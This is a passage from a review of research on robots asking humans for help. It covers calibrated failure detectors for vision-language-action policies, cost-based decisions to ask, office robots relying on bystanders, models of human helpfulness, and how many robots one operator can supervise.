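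The criticism seems right about the score, but not really about conformal prediction, which works with any score. A designer could use it to set the threshold on INSIGHT's own output. INSIGHT also has a serious weakness. When the objects were changed, it missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help, while the conformal threshold caught three-quarters of such steps.

Entropy can also be high when a policy doesn't need help, for example when it hasn't settled on one of many good ways to pick up a cup. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) similarly argues that token entropy and perplexity (a related measure of how surprising the output is) mostly reflect the spread of a policy's predictions. This spread comes largely from ambiguity in the data rather than from gaps in what the policy has learned.

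INSIGHT requested help more often when it was trained with strong labels than with weak ones. In a real-time comparison, the strong-label version requested help at 47% of the steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones. The weak-label version did so at 11% and 1%, and its first request in a failed attempt came about two steps later. A conformal threshold gave 12% and 3%. Karli and colleagues measured only whether the requests came at the right moments and didn't have anyone answer them, so there is no success rate with help to compare with those of KnowNo and policy steering.

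### Limiting missed failures and false alarms together

Several papers from later in 2026 try to raise the alarms earlier or make the guarantees more useful. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a detector that needs no examples of failure. It checks how unusual the model's internal activity is and whether successive planned movements are consistent.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train their detector on the part of each failed attempt that comes before the mistake. A detector trained on what happens after the mistake may learn to recognise a dropped bowl instead of warning the robot that it is about to drop one. They also choose the threshold to limit both missed failures and false alarms.

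An operator can't work out what share of a detector's alarms will be false from its false-alarm rate alone. That share also depends on how often the robot fails and how many of those failures the detector catches. Suppose 20 of every 100 attempts would fail. A detector that catches 70% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successes will produce 14 real alarms and 16 false ones, so more than half of the operator's interruptions will be unnecessary.

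On tasks like those used for calibration, both limits held in every run where Podolinsky and colleagues' method found a suitable threshold. It found none in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. That is useful to know before deployment, whereas the conformal methods they compared it with always supplied a threshold, whether or not it worked. The guarantee doesn't formally apply to unseen tasks, since they differ from the calibration tasks, but the limit on false alarms still held there in 40–86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods.

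The detector is still weak on real-robot tasks it has not seen before, where it caught about 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The best competing method caught 25%. Another AI model, Gemini, labelled the time of each failure from video, so these figures also depend on the accuracy of its labels.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) have a robot predict how far its next movement will be from what an expert would do, and hand over to the expert if the predicted difference is above a threshold. They choose the threshold by running the calibration tasks with each candidate and counting the tasks the robot doesn't finish, so failures of the arm count as well as bad plans.

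For example, a designer might allow a 10% failure rate and want to be 90% sure of meeting it. With ten candidate thresholds, each one has to pass a test at the 1% level. A threshold that leads to 3 failures in 100 tasks passes, because a robot with a true failure rate of 10% would do that well less than 1% of the time. A threshold that leads to 4 failures doesn't pass, because the chance is then 2.4%. The designer then picks the passing threshold that leads to the fewest requests for help.

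In simulation, this raised average task success by 9 to 11 percentage points compared with the same kind of policy working without an expert, and it met the target in most settings. The improvement comes partly from the expert's own actions, so the number of requests matters as much as the success rate.

### A broken cup and an injured person

All of these guarantees limit how often something goes wrong, but not how bad it is. If the target is to complete 85% of tasks, a robot that breaks a cup in the other 15% meets it, and so does one that breaks a cup in 14% and injures someone in 1%. KnowNo's target also treats a wrong action and a safe stop alike, because a task counts as incomplete if the operator halts the robot when the right option is missing.

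Suppose a robot has to carry a mug to the sink. It gives a score of 0.95 to carrying the mug at normal speed and 0.05 to carrying it slowly, in case it is full. With a score threshold of 0.22, only the first option is in the prediction set, so the robot sets off at normal speed. It would do the same whether the mug might contain cold water or boiling water. If the scores are accurate, the operator always answers correctly and a question costs $2, then under the ask-or-act threshold the robot should ask whenever a spill would cost more than $40. It should therefore go ahead at normal speed if the mug might contain cold water, but ask first if the water might be boiling.

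Setting a stricter target for dangerous tasks, such as 99% near people and 85% elsewhere, is sensible but requires a lot of data. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration examples for an error rate of 1%, and 9,999 for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Injuries should be much rarer than 1 in 401, but with 400 examples, any target stricter than that puts every option in the set, so the robot asks about everything.

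A designer could also limit the average harm instead of the error rate. Liu and colleagues use a framework that allows any loss between 0 and 1, but they score each task only as a success or a failure, so their limit doesn't account for how severe a failure is. A designer could instead score an injury as 1 and a broken cup as 0.001. Limiting the average to 0.001 would then permit one broken cup per task, or one injury per thousand tasks. Many people would reject that trade, but the designer would at least have stated it openly.

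Designers can also account for severity when they train the detector. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) rated a near miss as five times as serious as straying from the path and a collision as 25 times as serious, then gave more serious events more weight in training. In simulation, this raised the share of serious events that a simple detector caught from 85% to 98.5%, but false alarms rose from 14% to 33%. At equal false-alarm rates, a weighted detector caught 98.6% and an unweighted one 98.4%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from making the detector more cautious, which lowering its threshold would also have done. In a separate simulation that included collisions, the most cautious version caught 98% of them but raised false alarms in 80% of safe cases.

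*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) instead derives the thresholds from a table of costs. The system estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then chooses the response with the lowest expected cost.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the instruction is clear, and suppose the only other possibility is that it is unsafe. Carrying it out has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), and asking has an expected loss of p + 2(1 − p). The robot should carry out the instruction only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the only other possibility is that the instruction is ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. If the loss from an unsafe action is 100 instead of 20, the 95% threshold rises to 99%. The robot therefore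 needs more certainty to act when a mistake would do more harm, which a single confidence threshold can't achieve.

This only works if the probabilities are reasonably accurate, whereas KnowNo's guarantee holds even when they aren't. To get better probabilities, Derner asks a language model about each instruction ten times, adds its ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and adjusts the result using household examples with known answers. This takes 11 model outputs per decision instead of one.

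With three small language models, CATWAY's average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods in Derner's main comparison. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, CATWAY did significantly better in half of the comparisons and never significantly worse. It approved none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but a system that approves 1% of unsafe instructions would do as well about a quarter of the time. The tests covered only the decision about each written instruction, and no robot carried any of them out. The penalties in the table are Derner's stated preferences, not measurements of harm.

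## Does it matter whom the robot asks, and when?

KnowNo and the competence-aware planners are designed for an operator whose job is to answer their requests for help. The CoBots, four office robots at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly relied on whoever was nearby. They could navigate a building, carry messages and escort visitors, but they had no arms. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) describes how they asked people to press lift buttons and put objects in their baskets.

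The project calls this symbiotic autonomy. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) defines a symbiotic relationship as one in which the robot performs tasks for people and they help it in return. Neither side directs the other, so a passer-by is quite different from an operator. A passer-by may be absent, busy or wrong, and can walk away.

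### When a lost robot should stop and ask

The 2010 robot accompanied visitors to their meetings and sometimes got lost on the way. It estimated its position from Wi-Fi signals, keeping many guesses at once. It asked for help when the guesses were spread too widely (a standard deviation above two metres), or when some implied a turn and others implied going straight on. The visitor then clicked on a map to mark the robot's location.

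Rosenthal and colleagues sent the robot to twelve scheduled meetings, a total distance of 818 metres. It took 1,692 seconds without asking anyone for help. When it asked at either sign of trouble, it made 62 requests and took 2,015 seconds, because it spent over eight minutes waiting for answers. When it asked only if both signs were present, it made 8 requests and took 1,653 seconds.

The third rule cut the time by only about 2%, but it avoided most of the questions. Of the 62 requests, 19 came in corridors, where the robot's guesses about its position could be metres apart but it would keep going whichever was right, so an answer would not have changed its next move. Another 35 came at intersections, where the guesses often called for different moves but were often close enough together for the robot to act on its best estimate.

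Five real visitors then followed the robot to four meetings each. It asked them all nearly the same number of questions. Four thought that was too many, and one thought it was about right. Four would use the robot again, and the fifth would if it asked fewer questions. The sample is tiny, but the answers suggest that one fixed penalty for asking for help won't suit everybody.

### A longer route past more helpful people

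A robot that depends on bystanders can also choose whom it is likely to meet. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) gave the planner three numbers for the person in each office: availability (the chance of getting any answer), accuracy (the chance that an answer is right) and the cost of asking. The chance of getting a correct answer is availability times accuracy.

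Suppose a robot needs directions on the way to a laboratory, and loses five minutes if it doesn't get good ones. The short route takes two minutes, and people along it answer 30% of the time. The long route takes three minutes, and people along it answer 80% of the time. If 90% of answers are right on both routes, the robot gets good directions 27% of the time on the short route and 72% on the long one. The expected times are 2 + 0.73 × 5 = 5.65 minutes and 3 + 0.28 × 5 = 4.4 minutes, so the robot should take the long route. If it lost only two minutes without good directions, the short route would be quicker.

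Rosenthal and colleagues collected availability data for 78 offices and planned a journey to a laboratory in a part of the building with 37 offices along its corridors. The best route was longer than the shortest one but had more available people along it. They assumed that being asked was an equal burden for every occupant. The model also counts no burden when a question goes unanswered, on the grounds that it bothered nobody. That seems optimistic, since someone who ignores a robot at the door has still noticed it.

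The robot can learn how available and accurate people are as it works. But it asks for help because it is unsure of its location, so when nobody answers, it can't tell for certain who failed to respond. The learning algorithm therefore divides each missed response among the offices where the robot might be, in proportion to the estimated probability of each. In a simulation with two people who were available 70% and 40% of the time, the estimates reached 67% and 41%. Getting close took between 1,000 and 2,000 runs, which would mean asking two people a lot of questions.

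### Waiting at the lift or knocking on a door

In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people about whether a robot that needs a lift button pressed should ask someone already taking the lift or someone in an office. The person taking the lift can press the button with almost no trouble, while the person in the office has to stop work and walk there.

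Most people thought the robot should look for someone at the lift first. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting and on how often that week, and how recently, the robot had asked. They also disliked wasted trips. If they had helped when nobody else was at the lift, 69% would help again within eight hours, but only 47% would if someone else had turned up there in the meantime.

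The resulting algorithm sends the robot to the lift to wait. If nobody helps, it works out the expected cost of asking at each office:

travel + α × [interruption + w × (helper's walk + u × annoyance + (1 − s) × failure) + (1 − w) × next try] + (1 − α) × next try

Here α is the chance that the person is in, w the chance that they agree, u the chance that they find another helper already at the lift, and s the chance that they manage to help. An exact answer would require comparing every order in which the robot could try the offices, so the robot used a fixed penalty for a failed attempt and went to the office with the lowest cost.

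The robot must also decide how long to wait at the lift before going to fetch someone. Rosenthal and Veloso first tried a standard model of random arrivals, but with it the robot never left. They then used a puzzle about a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski. A skier who rents until the total rent equals the price of skis, and then buys, never spends more than twice what was necessary. Similarly, if fetching someone takes about three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes, which limits the total to about six.

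In simulation, a robot that only waited for help took 5 minutes on average to get it on one floor and 10 on another. A robot that went straight to the offices nearly always found help within three minutes, but interrupted someone every time. The combined method was faster than only waiting and slower than going straight to the offices, but compared with going straight there, the robot visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

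In the real building, a CoBot that only waited completed 66 trips between floors and found help after one minute on average, because people were curious about it and some followed it around. By the time Rosenthal and Veloso tried the combined method, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before going to look for someone. They compare this favourably with the expected 5 to 10 minutes, but the 190 seconds doesn't include the trip to an office. The two methods also can't be compared directly, because people's behaviour changed between the trials. This change shows that a robot's first few weeks are a poor guide to how much help it will get later.

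The CoBots kept running well beyond those weeks. Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, report that the four robots covered 1,006 km in 3,199 outings between May 2011 and November 2014, largely unmonitored, on 12 floors of three buildings. An operator had to correct a robot's estimate of its position in fewer than 7% of outings. Over 80% of the corrections came within the first half kilometre, largely because an operator had entered the starting position inaccurately.

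These figures measure navigation and don't measure how often people agreed to press a button. Still, robots without arms kept running errands in working offices for years, which would have been difficult if the occupants had stopped helping. In rare cases the robots emailed an administrator instead of asking a bystander, and the administrator could inspect and command them remotely.

### Helpful people and busy people

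A single availability figure doesn't show whether a person never helps or is just rushing to a meeting. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, separated a person's general helpfulness from their circumstances. They built a virtual office in which each participant played a computer technician who went from room to room doing repairs and lost points for being late. A mail robot sometimes stopped participants and asked them to lead it to a room.

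Researchers varied how much time people had and how often the robot asked for help. The 140 participants received 1,260 requests. They helped accurately with 29% of them, clicked "can't help" on 21%, ignored 45%, and helped wrongly or by mistake with 4%.

The model fitted to these responses gives the probability of help as 1/(1 + e^−f), where

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

In this formula, b is the person's busyness, which is the shortest time in which they could reach their next task divided by the time they have. ρ is the share of recent encounters in which the robot asked for help, and h is the person's helpfulness, which the robot has to infer and which is zero for an average person. The probabilities below are calculated from the formula for a robot that asks in one encounter out of five. "Helpful" and "unhelpful" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

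| Person | Free time | Just enough time to help | Just enough time for their own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 92% | 78% | 46% |
| Average | 49% | 24% | 7% |
| Unhelpful | 8% | 3% | 1% |

A helpful person in a hurry is about as likely to help the robot as an average person with free time. Frequent requests lower the chance of getting help only when people are busy. If the robot asks at every encounter, an average person's chance of helping falls from 24% to 11% when they are busy but stays at 49% when they have free time.

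The planner starts with no information about a new person and updates its estimate of h after each response, so it may ask a stranger partly to find out whether they are worth asking again. Nanavati and colleagues tested this with another 100 people. Each person met two robots, one using the full model and one using a model with either the personal or the situational part removed. The robot gained 1 point for a correct room and lost 0.2 for each request.

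| Average over 20 encounters | Full model | Situation only | Person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Requests that brought help | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Requests without help | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Score | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The clearest benefit of the full model is that the robot made fewer fruitless requests. It also reached the correct room slightly more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. A real robot would have to recognise people and judge how busy they are, whereas the virtual one was given this information.

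Such a robot would also send most of its requests to the people who are kindest to it. Nanavati and colleagues note that this could particularly burden women, since research finds that women tend to be more altruistic than men, or that others expect them to be. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. Without one, a planner that minimises the total cost of assistance would not spread the requests fairly.

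### Questions during a meal

When a robot feeds someone who cannot eat unaided, the obvious person to ask is the one eating, so the only question is when to ask. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot arm that picks up food with a fork in *To Ask or Not To Ask*. The arm can skewer a piece in six ways, and the wrong one may ruin a slice of banana.

Banerjee and colleagues first measured how much questions bother people. In an online study, 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them and 3 occupational therapists simulating such limitations answered a robot's questions, often while doing sums or transcribing a video. After every question, they rated their workload on a modified version of the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.36 for people without limitations and 0.40 for the others. The team used the ratings to train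 a model that predicts workload from the type, difficulty and timing of recent questions, without body sensors.

The robot asks for help if its uncertainty about which action is best is larger than this predicted workload multiplied by a weight. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance of success for its top choice, give or take 20 points, and 60% for the runner-up, give or take 25. The top choice might succeed only 50% of the time and the runner-up as much as 85%, so the uncertainty is the gap between them, 0.35. With a weight of 1, the robot would ask someone whose predicted workload is 0.30, but not someone whose predicted workload is 0.45 after several questions.

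In the main trial, 19 people each tried three versions of the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The selective version mostly asked about the banana and handled the rest alone. Its task success was 26% higher than the version that never asked, and the change in people's workload was 47% lower than with the version that always asked.

The case is less clear for the people who need such a robot. Only one of the 19 participants, a person with multiple sclerosis, had a severe mobility limitation, and that person reported a low workload with all three versions. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this was because the questions were easy and the person was used to asking for help. In their simulations, though, a workload model trained on people with limitations and the therapists made the robot ask for help with only 33% of foods, compared with 87% under the other group's model. Its average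 success per attempt was 0.34 instead of 0.67, so a robot that asks too rarely, to spare disabled users the work, may feed them badly. On the combined measure of success and workload, the robot in the simulations did no better with this model than robots that always or never asked.

### Predicting whether help will work

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the person always names the best action. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a robot that explores rough ground under a remote operator. If the robot gets stuck, the operator can place a waypoint on the map for it to drive to, but a novice may send it back into the same dead end.

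Let a be the robot's chance of making progress alone and h its chance with this operator's help. With F as the cost of failure and c as the cost of assistance, it should ask when

(h − a) × F > c

This is the ask-or-act threshold again, because 1 − a is the robot's chance of failing alone and 1 − h is its chance of failing with help. A request is worth making only if the robot would probably fail alone and this person's answer would probably help. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of getting out of a dead end by itself. An operator who can see the way out might raise that to 90%, but one who misreads the map might raise it only to 15%, which hardly justifies the request. The request also isn't worth making if the robot is merely slow and has an 85% chance of getting out alone.

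Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network with two predictors that correspond roughly to a and h. The autonomy predictor estimates how much progress the robot will make without assistance, and learns from periods when the robot was driving itself, excluding time spent following an operator's waypoint. The helpfulness predictor estimates how useful an intervention would be, and learns from how much new ground the robot covered after past interventions. Both use the robot's recent movement, its map of nearby obstacles and the history of alerts and interventions.

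The predictors do not make the decision themselves. They share most of their network with a third part, which estimates the long-run reward of alerting the operator and of carrying on. Training the predictors forces the shared part to represent what matters for both. The reward works like this:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot covers new ground during a time step | +1 |
| It covers none | −1 |
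| It alerts the operator, who intervenes, and it covers new ground | 6 to 11, more for a larger area |
| It alerts the operator, who intervenes, and it covers none | −1 |
| It alerts the operator, who does nothing, and it gets going anyway | −1 |
| It alerts the operator, who does nothing, and it stays stuck | +1 |

The large reward for a successful intervention is based on a comparison of the explored area before and after, not on what the robot would have managed alone, so an unnecessary alert can also earn it. To check whether the interventions made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

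Jiang and colleagues trained the network offline, using recorded missions rather than trial and error with people. The records covered 134 simulated missions, which they extended with artificial operators modelled on 27 real novices and experts. A network trained this way can overrate choices that are rare in the records, because the records contain nothing to correct the error. They therefore used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such choices.

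In simulation, they compared the learned policy with three others. A threshold policy raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in over 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. A score policy used fixed cut-offs on the two predictions, and a third used LinUCB, the algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues had built on. With novice operators, the robot explored 190 square metres under the threshold policy, 205 under the score policy, 206 under LinUCB and 217 under the learned policy. When the learned policy ran without the two predictors, the robot explored only 199, so the policy's advantage depended on them. With expert operators, the learned policy again came first, with 232 square metres against 224 for LinUCB.

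Twenty people then supervised a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in three 10-minute sessions in random order. Throughout, they also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
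| Recovery time after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy increased the explored area by 14% over threshold alerts. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about four fruitless alerts per session instead of nine. The results for area and workload are statistically strong, while those for the number and success of alerts only just reach significance. Recovery time and trust did not differ significantly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that threshold alerts may have seemed slightly more trustworthy because they came when the robot had visibly stopped, which is when people expect it to need help.

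Participants' workload was highest without alerts, because they had another job to do and had to keep checking on the robot. Well-timed alerts spared them this checking. A request for help may therefore reduce the overall workload of an operator who would otherwise have to watch the robot, although most planners count it purely as a burden.

The comparison on the real robot did not include the score or LinUCB policies, so it shows that learned alerts beat a simple rule, but not that they require such a complex method. The participants were also few and mostly novices, working on one kind of task in one place. The simulated operators replied to every alert immediately, which real operators can't always do, especially when several robots need help at the same time.

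## How many robots can one person help?

One person can look after several robots if each works unattended for much longer than it takes to help. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used this idea to estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long one round of help takes, including the time the operator needs to understand the problem. The estimate is

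fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that works alone for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a thirtieth of its operator's time, so its fan-out is 30. A robot that someone steers continuously has almost no neglect time and a fan-out of about 1. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same reasoning to judge how much time a robot's autonomy and interface leave its operator for other work.

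More autonomy doesn't always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would manage fewer robots. A high fan-out can also reflect poor performance. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to run into trouble, but it also gets less done.

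### Races through a simulated maze

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the estimate by having groups of eight people race for cash prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
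| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

From these races, Olsen and Wood calculated about the same interaction time for all three robots on the larger screen. This supports the estimate, because the robots had identical controls and differed only in how long they could work alone.

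However, interaction time changed when Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. People kept 4.4 slow bouncing robots in motion but only 1.6 of the fastest ones, and each interaction took about 40% longer with the slow robots. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra work of checking more robots, choosing one and remembering what it was doing. A designer who measures interaction time with a single robot will therefore probably overestimate how many a person can handle.

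Neglect time measured with nobody watching is also too high. People often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. The simulated robots never crashed, so people might trust real ones even less.

In other cases the estimate is too low. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that an operator who can send one command to several robots spends less time on each. Sometimes the limit comes from the task rather than the operator, because a job with two targets does not need a third robot.

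### A queue for one operator

Fan-out is calculated from averages, so it ignores what happens when two robots need help at once. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each robot asks for help every 30 minutes on average and each answer takes one minute on average. With N robots, the operator is busy for a share ρ = N/30 of the time. If requests arrive randomly and independently, and the length of the answers varies randomly too, a standard result from queueing theory gives

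mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × 1 minute

| Robots | Operator busy | Mean wait for an answer to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 minutes |

With 30 robots, the fan-out estimate, the queue would grow without limit. The wait rises steeply even well below that number because a busy operator has little spare time to clear a backlog.

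The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are waiting. This suits robots that can carry on with other work while they wait. If each robot instead stops and sends no further requests until the operator has helped it, the mean wait is only about 1.3 minutes with 20 robots and 2.6 minutes with 27. But with 27 robots, each one spends 11% of its time waiting or getting help.

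Sharing operators also shortens the wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) suggests estimating the number of remote operators needed with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. In the illustration, two operators sharing 40 robots are each busy two-thirds of the time, the same as one operator with 20. The formula gives a mean wait of 48 seconds instead of two minutes, because one operator can often answer while the other is busy.

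None of this holds if the requests have a common cause. If a network fault makes all 20 robots ask at once and each answer takes a minute, the last robot waits 19 minutes and the average wait is 9.5 minutes, even though the operator is normally free a third of the time. If requests were independent, the chance of 20 in a given minute would be less than one in a billion billion, so a company that relied on the formula would never staff for such a surge. But one happened in San Francisco, when a power cut left many robotaxis needing help at the same time.

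*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day of training with 96 real robots. They had 30 faults, but many came in clusters. In one case, a shortage of computer memory stopped four robots within two minutes of each other.

### Which robot gets help first?

Olsen and Goodrich considered three ways to choose which waiting robot the operator should help next. Taking the robots in rotation requires no thought, but an urgent case may wait its turn. Letting the operator choose takes longer as the number of robots grows. An automatic ranking avoids both problems if it measures the right thing, but one based on lack of progress would keep sending the operator to a robot with a broken wheel.

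The best order depends on what the ranking measures. Here are three invented robots, each of which would lose $50 by failing:

| Robot | Chance of failing alone | Chance of failing with help | Expected saving | Time needed | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | $5 | 1 minute | $5 |
| B | 30% | 2% | $14 | 4 minutes | $3.50 |
| C | 20% | 4% | $8 | 1 minute | $8 |

Ranking by risk puts A first, although help would make little difference to it. Ranking by expected benefit puts B first. If the operator's time is scarce, C should go first, because it gains the most per minute of help.

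Even the saving per minute leaves out what happens to a robot while it waits. A robot that has stopped somewhere safe may lose only time, but one still moving may be about to get stuck. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) account for this in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* by treating the choice of which robot to help as a restless bandit problem. A bandit problem is like choosing which of several slot machines to play, and it is "restless" if the machines keep changing while nobody plays them.

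In one model, delivery robots travel through a series of waypoints. A robot that gets stuck in a fault, such as a pothole, stays there until an operator takes over. Operators can also help a robot that isn't stuck yet. With seven waypoints, each robot has 15 possible states, so ten robots have about 577 billion combinations, far too many to plan for all the robots together.

Dahiya and colleagues consider one robot at a time and imagine a fee for each time step of an operator's help. The robot should accept help when the fee is low and work alone when it is high. The fee at which both choices are equally good is the robot's Whittle index. If there are three operators, they help the three robots with the highest indexes. Adding a robot to the fleet requires calculating the index only for that robot.

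This shortcut doesn't guarantee the best allocation, and it works only if raising the charge never changes a robot's best choice from going without help to getting it. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 randomly generated problems met this condition, depending on how much weight the model gave to later costs. In simulations small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the shortcut's cost was at most 1.13 times the lowest possible.

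With larger fleets, the index rule had lower costs than three simpler rules. The worst was to wait until robots were stuck and then choose among them at random. Under every rule, the cost per robot rose with the number of robots per operator, so good allocation helps but doesn't remove the need for enough operators. The simulations assumed that all operators were equally good and that the chances of success and failure were known.

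### Fleet-DAgger and the return on human effort

Robots can also learn from help, and this changes which ones should get it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied a fleet in which all the robots run the same policy and learn from every correction. Helping one robot may then reduce the help all of them need later.

At each step, their system decides which people help which robots. A person can either control a robot remotely or reset one that can't continue, for example by putting back a cube that it has pushed out of reach. Hoque and colleagues score an allocation by its return on human effort:

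return = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

A fleet scores higher on this measure when it gets more done with less help, but a neglected fleet can outscore one that completes far more tasks. Suppose ten people look after 100 robots, and each completed task earns a reward of 1. A fleet that completes 1,000 tasks with 199 units of human time scores 0.5, while one that completes only ten tasks with no help scores 1. The measure is therefore more informative alongside the number of completed tasks, which Hoque and colleagues also report.

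Their best rule prioritizes robots that can't continue, then those that are uncertain what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period it leaves stuck robots idle, because while the policy is poor, demonstrating what to do is more useful than repeatedly resetting the robots. Each person must also stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

They tested the rule with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking and a robot hand turning a cube. With the rule, the robots completed more tasks than with the alternatives and achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort. But the supervisors were trained programs that had perfect information about each robot's situation and switched between robots instantly.

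In a test with four real robot arms pushing cubes and two people helping over the internet, the rule still came first, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest the margin was small partly because people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The robots learned to be uncertain in those situations and asked for help even though any of the pushes would have worked.

### Recent ratios, from three robots to twelve

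No single number fits every kind of robot. In a search-and-rescue study, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. In *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface*, 11 people each directed three robots. They were free about 90% of the time when the robots navigated autonomously, but most were free less than 10% of the time when they steered by hand. Since the three autonomous robots together took up about a tenth of a person's time, the fan-out formula gives about 30 robots per person, but the trial didn't test that many.

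Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one person could monitor five self-driving vehicles efficiently without overload, although too many messages became distracting. In a remote-monitoring experiment in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, each vehicle had a problem that might need intervention about once every ten minutes, and these problems lasted 51 seconds on average. If an operator attended to each problem from start to finish, five vehicles would take up 43% of their time, and the fan-out would be nearly 12. The Coventry figure is less than half that, which is plausible for someone who also has to watch the vehicles between problems.

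Dividing the work is another way to raise the ratio of robots to people. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve real robots doing laboratory tasks such as moving test tubes. One walked among the robots, reset the equipment and pressed a key when a robot needed help. The other stayed in one place and took control of robots through a virtual-reality headset. A model trained on past takeovers also flagged robots that seemed to need a person to take over.

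After one or two rounds of training on the resulting data, the robots succeeded in 80–95% of attempts and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before. The arrangement therefore produced useful training data, but these figures do not measure how hard the two people had to work.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the workload from tests with one robot. Moving test tubes required 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds of operation, so ten robots would keep one person busy 31% of the time. For three other tasks, the estimates were between 8.5% and 24%. The paper warns that these averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots could wait for help.

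The number of robots can also change during a shift. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

When the number of drones rose slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report the same or lower workload than those who had seen no change. When it fell slightly, they tended to report the same or higher workload, as if the effort of the previous clip had carried over. These differences disappeared with larger changes, but accuracy fell when eight or more drones joined at once. The effects were modest, and spotting a missing drone is quite different from solving its problem, but the results suggest adding robots to an operator's fleet gradually.

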